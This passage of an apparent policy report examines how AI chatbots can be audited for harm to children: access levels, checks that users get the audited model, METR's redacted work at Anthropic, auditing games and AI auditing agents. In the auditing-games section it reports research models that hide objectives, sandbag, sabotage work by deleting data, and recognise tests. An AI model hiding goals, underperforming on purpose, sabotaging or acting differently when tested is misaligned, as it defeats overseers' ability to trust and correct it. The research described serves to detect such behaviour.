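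Casper and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and internal test results, which largely overlaps with documentary access. For an image generator, the training data may be the most useful of these. Earlier audits cited by Casper and colleagues found overlooked child-abuse material in widely used training datasets. An auditor who finds such material learns something about the generator's risk without prompting it to produce an illegal image.

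How much of this applies to consumer products depends on the harm. The strongest white-box attacks use gibberish that a depressed 15-year-old would not type, so they are little help in estimating how often Juniper would fail that child. They matter more for an image generator, because a prompt that defeats its safeguards can spread among people who want sexual images of someone they know. The point about hidden filters applies directly to chatbots, but an auditor needs only a way to switch the filter off, not access to the weights.

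*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access provides concrete evidence about the specific system, works the same way on any model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open the question of when auditors need more, so its position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than it first appears. Its claim that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice is less convincing, because it holds only if the auditor gets the same system as everyone else. The theory of manipulated audits covers companies that break this condition.

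Companies object to giving auditors access mainly because of security, trade secrets and cost. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. The security objection has some basis. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models and handles developers' confidential information, had two security incidents in 2026. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. That attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses.

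Casper and colleagues reply that the weights can stay on the developer's servers, and that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, since developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. They also note that financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts and professional rules that penalise leaks. This is a good answer for trade secrets, but it is less reassuring for chat logs, because a leak would mainly hurt the users, most of whom would not know that an audit was taking place.

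Later work mostly supports the view that black-box testing is necessary but not sufficient. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a 2024 proof about models flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. It is less clear that auditors of consumer products need weights. For Juniper, auditors would probably learn more from a filter switch, complete test records and a sample of conversations than from the weights, at less risk to the supplier.

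### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that auditors state how deeply they looked. They define frontier AI auditing as a rigorous outside check of what a leading developer claims about safety and security, and of how well its products and conduct meet accepted standards, by auditors who have "deep, secure access to non-public information". A test through the public interface alone is not an audit under this definition. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rise from 1 to 4:

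| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | No glaring problems in the system tested | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the model's internals; safety arguments, test logs and incident records; interviews across the company | Would catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
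| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Would catch most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Would catch deliberate deception, even by a determined company | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much auditors rely on what the company tells them. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they trust their monitoring equipment, and at AAL-4 they test that equipment too.

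Only AAL-1 was achievable when the proposal appeared. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain.

A child-safety audit based only on documents would fall short of AAL-1, which includes the auditor's own tests of the system. California's law entitles auditors to documents but not to tests. An auditor who spent three months reading Juniper's test logs and incident records would meet some conditions for AAL-2 but would still not have done the testing that AAL-1 includes. If the maker also provided test accounts and a way to switch off the filter, the audit could reach AAL-1. Reaching AAL-2 would require interviews, reruns of the company's tests, some access to the supplier's model and a check on the version in use.

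The AALs depend partly on how much of the product and company the auditor examined, so they do not correspond directly to the accountants' two strengths of assurance. Juniper's process auditor could give reasonable assurance without sending the chatbot a message, but her audit would still be below AAL-1.

Brundage and colleagues designed the scale for developers of leading models and exclude companies that only deploy other firms' models. It therefore suits an audit of ChatGPT better than one of Juniper, although their list of risks includes addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. Price is another obstacle for small companies. At Juniper's annual revenue of $40 million, an AAL-1 audit would cost between 0.75% and 1.5% of revenue, and an AAL-2 audit at least 2.5%. For a company with revenue at California's $500 million threshold, an AAL-2 audit would cost at least 0.2%. Auditing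 a single companion app may well cost less than auditing a frontier developer.

Under the proposal, if a company withholds access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. For example, if Juniper's maker refused to switch off the filter, the auditor could decline to support its claim that the filter works. Brundage and colleagues also propose that an independent mediator settle disputes over access requests, because some refusals are reasonable.

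### Giving access without giving the information away

The simplest method is to bring auditors to the information. Nuclear inspectors have long worked this way, and Casper and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could examine weights in a secure room at the developer's offices. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, now does something similar for internal records. It has begun to give a METR team employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

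On-site work takes a lot of skilled time. METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a person-year on one subject at one company. Auditors who use the company's computers may also struggle to keep their test questions secret. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments so that the company can't watch or influence the tests.

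Remote access can achieve much of the same. The auditor writes a program to analyse the model, and the company runs it on its own servers and returns only the results. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access, because the auditor can study the weights without being able to copy them. In one version, the auditor first develops the program on a mock model with mock data. But some results reveal more than they appear to. For instance, certain combinations of weights and internal activity could let someone reconstruct part of the model. Companies therefore need a way to challenge a request, and somebody has to rule on the challenge.

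A secure enclave protects both the company's model and the auditor's test questions. It is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The company loads its model, the auditor loads the questions, and only the agreed result comes out. In an attested test run, the hardware also signs a record of which model and test program it ran, so the company cannot substitute a safer model for the test. Brundage and colleagues report that the non-profit OpenMined has tried mutually protected evaluations with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips. The trial covered only small systems that were not in commercial use, so it is evidence that the method can work but does not show what it would cost for a large chatbot. Attestation also covers only the test run, so the company could still serve customers a different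 model.

Chat logs need a different kind of protection because the private information in them belongs to users. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. For a chatbot, a language model could read each conversation, write a short description without names or places, and group similar descriptions. The auditor would see only the groups and their sizes. The system would leave out very small groups so that no one could recognise an individual.

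Leaving out small groups can hide what the auditor is looking for. Suppose Juniper has 200,000 conversations in a month. In 200 of them, the user describes a plan for self-harm, and in 20 of those Juniper encourages it. If the system leaves out groups of fewer than 50, the auditor learns about the 200 conversations but not that Juniper encouraged self-harm in 20 of them. The company could report the number of failures separately without describing any conversation, or let one auditor read those 20 on its premises under a strict duty of confidentiality.

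The summaries can also be wrong in the same ways as an automated grader. If the language model recognises 80% of conversations about self-harm, it will miss 40 of the 200. An auditor can measure this error rate by inserting invented conversations and checking how many the summaries describe correctly. Without this check, the group sizes look more precise than they are.

### Checking that users get the audited model

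An audit is of little use if customers are using a different model from the one audited. A cryptographic commitment partly solves this problem. The company runs the model's weights through a standard formula that produces a short code, and gives the code to the auditor. If anyone later changes even one weight, the formula produces a different code. Producing the code takes little computing power and reveals nothing useful about the weights. But the auditor can only use it to check that a file hasn't changed, and still needs another way to confirm that this file produces the replies customers receive.

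Auditors can check whether the model on sale has been switched for a different one by comparing its replies with those of the model they audited. Brundage and colleagues include such "statistical model signatures" among the methods for AAL-2. Suppose the audited model answers a harmless question with "yes" half the time, and the model on sale does so 60% of the time. About 390 replies from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. That is far fewer than the nearly 12,000 messages per version needed to detect a doubling of Juniper's harm rate, because the auditor can choose questions on which different models tend to disagree.

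The test is much weaker against small or partial changes:

| What the company changed | Difference in how often the answer is "yes" | Replies needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| A different model for everyone | 10 percentage points | About 390 |
| A slightly altered model for everyone | 1 percentage point | About 39,000 |
| The different model, for a random 5% of messages | 0.5 percentage points | About 157,000 |

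Combining many questions reduces these numbers, but the pattern remains. If the company sends only children's accounts to a cheaper model, a test run from adult accounts will not detect the switch, however large the test is.

A detected difference is not necessarily a problem, because new instructions to the chatbot or a changed filter can alter its replies while the model stays the same, but it is a reason to ask for the change log. A test that finds no difference supports the company's claim, but it cannot rule out a small change that matters only when a user mentions self-harm. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes any judgement based on a model's output alone as unreliable.

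Anthropic proposes a stronger check, in which the provider commits to a model and then proves mathematically, without revealing the weights, that this model produced a particular reply. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that the company's prototype, FlashProve, can prove 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for a model with 400 billion parameters on a single H100 chip. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

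At that rate, no company is likely to prove every reply it sends, but an auditor does not need proof of them all. A test of 1,000 conversations, each with forty messages of 100 tokens, contains 4 million tokens. If the system has to process each token only once, one chip could prove the whole test in about ten hours. Random checks would take even less computation. If 1% of replies came from the wrong model, an auditor who demanded proofs for 300 random replies would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one.

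A proof of this kind identifies the model but does not show whether it is safe. By itself, it would not cover Juniper's filter, a separate program that the product manager weakened in May. Juniper's maker would also need its supplier to produce the proofs.

### What METR saw at Anthropic, and what the public saw

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is a recent example of deep access with limited publication. It concerned the pace of AI research, not consumer harm, so it provides no evidence about how Claude treats children. But it shows what an outsider can learn by comparing a company's published risk assessment with its internal records.

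METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each stage, test scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. METR also held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

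METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. An estimate from test scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

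Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details were confidential and could help rival developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

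After Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report, METR used the same access to check it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Part of the dispute concerned wording that outsiders could not have questioned. The public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97,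 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was arguably accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

Juniper's assessment could have the same fault. Juniper's maker might publish that the risk is "below our limit" while the internal version puts the rate at 4.9 harmful replies per 1,000 against a limit of 5. Black-box testing would not reveal that the company had doubts about its own figure. An auditor with both documents would notice those doubts in minutes, without access to the model's weights.

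An auditor can sometimes find a weakness without new data. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR thought the survey showed little about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Checking whether measurements are sound depends mostly on the auditor's expertise.

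Redactions do not always undermine a public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. Readers know whether the redactions mattered only because METR had negotiated the right to tell them. The audit summaries that operators write under California's law need not mention gaps in access. Requiring auditors to state whether redactions affected their conclusions would give readers that information without exposing trade secrets.

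## Experiments on what auditors find and report

An auditor with good access can still miss a fault, or find it and leave it out of the report. Both failures are hard to study in real audits because nobody knows for certain what the auditor should have found. In an experiment, researchers can plant a fault in a model and see whether auditors find it, or send a second inspector to repeat the auditor's measurements and compare the results. The experiments on finding faults involve AI, but the best evidence on honest reporting comes from a trial of pollution auditors in India.

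### What human auditors find

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden fault and another team tries to work out what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an influential one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from the program that graded its answers in training, even when users would not want it. They then trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four auditing teams identified the objective. These three had the model's weights and training data, and they searched the data, studied the model's internal activity and tried unusual prompts. The fourth team had only black-box access and failed to identify the objective.

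This result supports the case for deeper access, but it comes from one model and four teams. The winners had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the game which mattered more. The data was also unusually revealing because it included documents describing the kind of behaviour the teams were looking for. Juniper's maker would not have written a training document explaining that the filter misses harm in long conversations.

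Auditors with deeper access still misclassified most of the models in a harder game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which were sandbagging (performing worse on tests than they could). The auditors could read test transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. After 160 person-hours, they had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they identified the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly, which is slightly worse than guessing.

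The makers of the innocent models had added odd behaviors, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The extra training was also hard to interpret, because a single correct worked example restored the hidden ability in both sandbagging models but sometimes improved innocent models too. In an easier practice game, the auditors had only 40 person-hours and did better with prompts and transcripts alone, so the difficulty of the fault probably mattered more than the time available.

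Taylor and colleagues tested one team of auditors on ten models, against opponents who were trying to deceive them. That resembles an audit of a dishonest developer more than a careless one. Sandbagging is also harder to prove than most harm from generated content. An auditor who suspects it has to show that the model could have done better, whereas a reply that encourages a child to self-harm is evidence by itself.

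When the fault was not concealed, one person found it quickly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

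The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but it lost that evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A chatbot could similarly have a good average safety score but fail badly in a few conversations about suicide, and an auditor who received only the averages would not know which conversations to read.

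Anthropic's staff tested Anthropic's own method, with one auditor and models that did not try to hide. The sabotaging models also misbehaved in some work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch.

### AI agents as auditors

Researchers can measure how often an AI agent succeeds at an auditing game because it can start afresh thousands of times, whereas a person knows the answer after playing once. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an agent that attempted the game by Marks and colleagues. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours and gave an agent 13 sets of tools, with 16 attempts at each model for each set.

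Two other studies also measured false alarms. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested agents that look for customers who retrain a company's model for harmful purposes. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted a flaw in 24 of 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to audit all 32. The agent could only send inputs and read the predictions.

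| Study | What counted as success | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Identifying the hidden objective | 13% for a single agent; 42% when many agents pooled their findings | Not measurable, since the only model had the fault |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Naming the planted behaviour in one of ten guesses | 35.5% by chat alone; 58.0% with the best tool | Not measurable, since every model had a planted behaviour |
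| *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* | Flagging a harmful retraining | About 50% | 1% |
| Liu and Yang | Reporting the planted flaw | 96% of 72 runs | 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw reported at least one problem |

The detection rates are not comparable because they depend so much on the fault. In *AuditBench*, average success ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending only on how the researchers had trained the models to have the behaviour and to hide it. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since a report that listed ten possible faults, nine of them wrong, would not be much use to a regulator.

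In ordinary chat, the agent reliably found planted flattery and a hidden goal of making users emotionally attached, which is encouraging for audits of companion chatbots. It did much worse when a model treated one group differently. Chat usually failed to expose a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally, but a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 29 of 32 attempts. An auditor relying on chat could similarly miss a chatbot that fails only with users it takes to be children.

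More access did not always help these agents. The three best tools were all black-box, and one white-box tool cut the success rate to 22.3%, largely by sending the agent after false leads. The agent never used another tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Anthropic, by contrast, found that white-box tools and a search of the training data were key to solving the game by Marks and colleagues. The agent in *AuditBench* ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might use the same access better.

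False alarms are the larger problem in the study by Liu and Yang. The agent listed an average of 17 problems per run on the clean models and 10 on the flawed ones. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the program could not find in the model. When a model had a planted flaw, the flaw nearly always came first on the list, so a reader who checked only the top item would usually have found it.

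A simple program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but its developers knew what kinds of flaw to look for, and the agent's instructions named the same three kinds. Most of the flaws were large, and each model had only 25 inputs, whereas a chatbot accepts any message. The 96% detection rate therefore does not show how often an agent would find an unknown fault in Juniper.

As with automated graders, even a 1% false-alarm rate means that most warnings will be false if harmful retraining is rare, and someone has to investigate them all. AI agents therefore seem most useful for producing leads that a person or a program then checks, as Liu and Yang recommend.

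Models can also recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones internally, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that this can change their behaviour. An audit based on recognisable tests may therefore overstate a product's safety. If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked (45.5% against 12.5%) but mentioned them unprompted less often (2.3% against 11.0%).

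### Whether auditors report what they find

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly outside audit since 1996. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different audit system and kept the rest in the existing one.

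| | Usual arrangement | Trial | Possible version for chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | The researchers assign one at random | A regulator assigns one from a list of qualified auditors |
| Payment | The factory pays, about $480 on average | A central pool pays a fixed $900 | Companies pay into a fund, which pays a fixed fee |
| Back-checks | None | Engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced, typically ten days later | A second auditor repeats a random share of the tests |
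| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, $700 to $1,050 depending on how well the auditor's readings match the back-checks | Better pay for auditors whose results hold up |

To find out how honest the usual auditors were, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories in the old system. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 7% of these factories as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors had reported 73% as just under the limit, compared with 19% in the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

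Factories paid less for an audit, on average, than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors probably never took them all. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so it is unlikely that the trial merely attracted more honest auditors.

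Factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the trial group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, mainly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which still often exceeded the limit.

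The trial tested all the reforms together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This suggests the pay affected reporting, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. Two years may also be too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually start to collude. About 30% of the factories submitted no report in a given year, under either system.

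### What carries over to AI audits

The conflict of interest in Gujarat's factory audits is what carries over most easily to AI audits. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient with either kind of client. Conduct rules may not be enough to prevent this. Gujarat already required qualified teams, made auditors renew their certificates every two years, limited them to three years in a row with one factory, and could bar them for false reports. The independence rules in AB 1405 and SB 813 differ in detail from Gujarat's, but they also let the company choose its auditor.

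Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI products. An inspector can measure soot with standard equipment and get a clear number, but harm rates from small samples are hard to compare between two testers. If Juniper's auditor reports 4 harmful replies in 1,000 and a back-check finds 7, chance could easily explain the gap. A back-check can more easily catch an auditor who greatly understates the harm rate. If the auditor reported harm in 5 of 500 long conversations and a back-check found it in 6 of 100, an excess that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

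Chatbot audits have one advantage over pollution audits, because an auditor can save every test conversation, whereas waste water flows away. A second reader can then label the same conversations, which removes most of the random variation between samples. The back-checker would still have to run some new conversations on the same version of the product to check that the auditor didn't invent or discard any of the originals. A back-check after ten days might come too late if the company had updated the chatbot by then.

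A bigger difference is that Gujarat had a clear legal limit for soot and dust, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so anyone with the reading could tell whether a factory had broken it. Californian law sets no maximum rate of harmful replies, and two honest auditors might disagree about whether a reply would harm a "reasonable child". Paying auditors for accuracy could therefore reward them for guessing what the back-checker will think. A regulator would first need to specify the test conversations and the rules for labelling replies, while keeping some of the conversations secret. China's numerical standard comes closer to this.

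An AI auditor can also help a client without falsifying anything, by agreeing to a narrow audit. Juniper's process auditor honestly reported that the filter ran on every reply. A back-check of her 300 sampled replies would have confirmed this, but neither the audit nor the back-check would have revealed that the filter failed in long conversations. In Gujarat, auditors had much less room to choose what to measure because the regulator fixed the report format and the list of pollutants. Random assignment and central payment would remove a reason for AI auditors to choose easy tests, but back-checkers would also need authority to run different tests.

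Honest reports also changed behaviour only where factories risked harsh penalties. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories. It reserved the harshest penalties for extreme pollution, which is where the reductions occurred. The regulator also received the auditors' full reports, whereas California's Attorney General will normally see only a summary written by the company. A more honest auditor might therefore have little effect on a company willing to risk a fine.

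### Who should choose and pay the auditor

One reasonable argument for letting the company choose its auditor is expertise. An auditor of Juniper needs to understand language models, adolescent mental health and the company's own systems, and a random draw might produce a specialist in recruitment software. Auditors also need time to learn about a new client. Duflo and colleagues accept this point for complex fields such as financial auditing and suggest that assignments there could last longer than a year.

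Speed matters more for chatbots than for factories. From 2029, a new chatbot for children in California will need an audit before launch. A company that chooses its own auditor can bring one in during development, while a company that waits for officials to assign one may have a finished product it can't sell. Companies may also cooperate more readily with auditors they trust to keep trade secrets.

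Competition gives auditors a reason to work efficiently, and a company can save money by buying one audit that satisfies several laws. Back-checks would add between $60,000 and $120,000 to the cost of an AAL-1 audit, if repeating a fifth of the audit costs a fifth as much. The reforms in Gujarat cost about $1,300 per factory, against estimated benefits of $7,300, but Duflo and colleagues call those figures tentative. Nobody can yet put a similar value on reducing the number of harmful conversations.

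Reputation may also keep auditors honest. If parents and regulators learn which auditors are strict, a company with a safe product has a reason to hire one of them. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. They think reputation works better when a few large firms dominate the market, but point out that reputation did not keep American financial reporting reliable.

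The arguments about expertise and speed are mostly reasons to assign auditors carefully. A regulator could match auditors to products by skill, choose at random among those who qualify, assign them months ahead and keep them in place for two audits. The cost argument is weaker, since audit prices in Gujarat were low partly because auditors skipped some of the work.

A shortage of auditors would be harder to overcome. The trial drew on about 40 audit firms. If only three firms can competently test a companion chatbot, choosing among them at random adds little independence, and the back-checker will be a competitor that expects its own audits to be checked by the same few firms next year. Until there are more auditors, it may be more practical to use the approach available to Ofcom in the UK, where the regulator appoints or approves the expert and sets the questions, and the company pays.

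India has since adopted part of the trial's design nationally. Its Environment Audit Rules, notified on 29 August 2025, assign projects to auditors at random and ban auditors from auditing anyone with whom they have financial, family or professional ties, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will also need repeat audits where the risk is high and pooled fees, so that the audited company does not pay the auditor directly. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and poor transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

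Adopting only part of the design could be a mistake, because Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on each other. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of the tests, a randomly assigned auditor may still skip them. If companies keep choosing their own auditors, back-checks will catch some false reports, but a reputation for leniency will still bring auditors business.

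## Tests of harmful output in products on the market

Charities, academics and industry groups test products already on sale and publish the results. The company behind the product did not hire them, so they have no client to please. They rarely see the company's internal records, but they can find out how a product replies to a child in distress, which an auditor who only reads documents cannot do.

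Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that proposed California's ballot measure with OpenAI, runs one such testing programme through its Youth AI Safety Institute. Common Sense Media says the Institute's funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. The Institute has sole control over its standards and results, and Common Sense has criticised both ChatGPT and Claude, but taking money from AI companies still creates conflicts of interest.

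### Building an outside test

Testers start by deciding what counts as harm. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* lists five severe harms, called Red Lines: helping with suicide or self-harm, sexual exploitation (including fake media), dangerous substances, or disordered eating, and reinforcing beliefs detached from reality.

These categories are too broad to score directly, so testers also need a question they can answer for each reply. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) tested AI Overview, which summarises search results, and AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot. For messages that showed a mental health crisis, the main question was whether the reply gave a hotline or a medical referral.

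Common Sense draws on experts, existing benchmarks and real conversations between children for its prompts. The Google test included 652 mental health prompts across both features, and the testers judged that 214 on each feature clearly needed a referral. They based the detection rate on those 214, which makes sense because a teenager who asks what ADHD is does not need a crisis line. The rate therefore depends on the testers' judgement of which prompts clearly needed a referral.

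Testers need accounts that the product treats as a child's. Common Sense set up Google accounts for an 11-year-old with parental supervision and a 15-year-old without it, both with Google's filter for explicit content switched on. The replies were essentially the same for both ages.

The testers ran some prompts as single searches and others in sequences, to see whether earlier messages changed later replies. They also repeated many prompts. On history questions, 43% of repeated searches produced answers that differed in accuracy, depth or perspective.

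People then grade the replies and turn the grades into a rating. Common Sense combines the severity of each harm with its likelihood. A severe harm that is more than "unlikely" makes the product an "unacceptable risk", however well it does elsewhere. This rule stops good homework help from cancelling out bad crisis replies, but a product that fails 6% of the time could get the same rating as one that fails 60% of the time.

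Common Sense asks the company for information before testing and shows it the findings before publication, but does not let it edit them. Robbie Torney, who leads the Institute's AI assessments, acknowledges in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that the whole process can take weeks. He also points out that the product may have changed by the time the report appears.

### How AILuminate differs

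AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit consortium MLCommons, trades realism for scale. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe its first full version:

| | Common Sense Media's Google test | AILuminate v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | The public service, through children's accounts | General-purpose chatbots, some of them through a programming interface (API) |
| Harms | Five Red Lines, within eight broader principles | 12 hazards, including self-harm, child sexual exploitation and hate |
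| Size | More than 2,600 interactions | 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each hazard |
| Length | Single searches and sequences | One prompt and one reply |
| Grading | Researchers and specialists | Several language models, with people checking a small share |
| Result | Five levels of risk | Five grades, from Poor to Excellent |

Half of AILuminate's prompts represent a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and the other half represent a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None represent an expert attacker who adapts to each refusal.

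MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them. It provides a separate practice set of 12,000 prompts, a tenth of which are public. Companies that advertise their results may not change the tested system's instructions, weights or safety features, and a company that breaks the rules risks a permanent ban.

Most of the grades are relative. "Excellent" requires harmful replies to no more than 0.1% of prompts, but the other grades compare the chatbot with a reference, which is the worse of the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. A chatbot is "Good" if its rate of harmful replies is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's. If the reference failed on 4% of self-harm prompts, a chatbot that failed on 5% would be "Good", which a parent would probably not guess from the label.

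Graders' false alarms distort relative grades less than absolute ones. MLCommons tuned its graders to miss as few harmful replies as possible, so they wrongly flag many acceptable ones. They make the same mistake with the reference's replies, so the false alarms largely cancel out in the comparison. "Excellent" is an absolute standard, so false alarms count in full. If the graders wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable replies, a chatbot that gave no harmful replies would score ten times the limit for that grade. Ghosh and colleagues consider grader error the largest source of error they have seen, and warn that the uncertainty around a result can span several grades.

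In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It plans to sell or supply testing on private benchmarks and turn the results into a risk label for non-specialists. Developers could practise before taking the official test, which would help them fix faults. The label would be more informative if it also showed how many times the developer had taken the official test.

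### Questions about suicide

Ryan McBain of RAND, a research organisation, and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to questions about suicide. They put 30 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, for a total of 9,000 replies, according to HealthDay (2025). Thirteen clinical psychologists and psychiatrists had first rated how risky each question was, one of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025). The ratings had five levels, from very low to very high.

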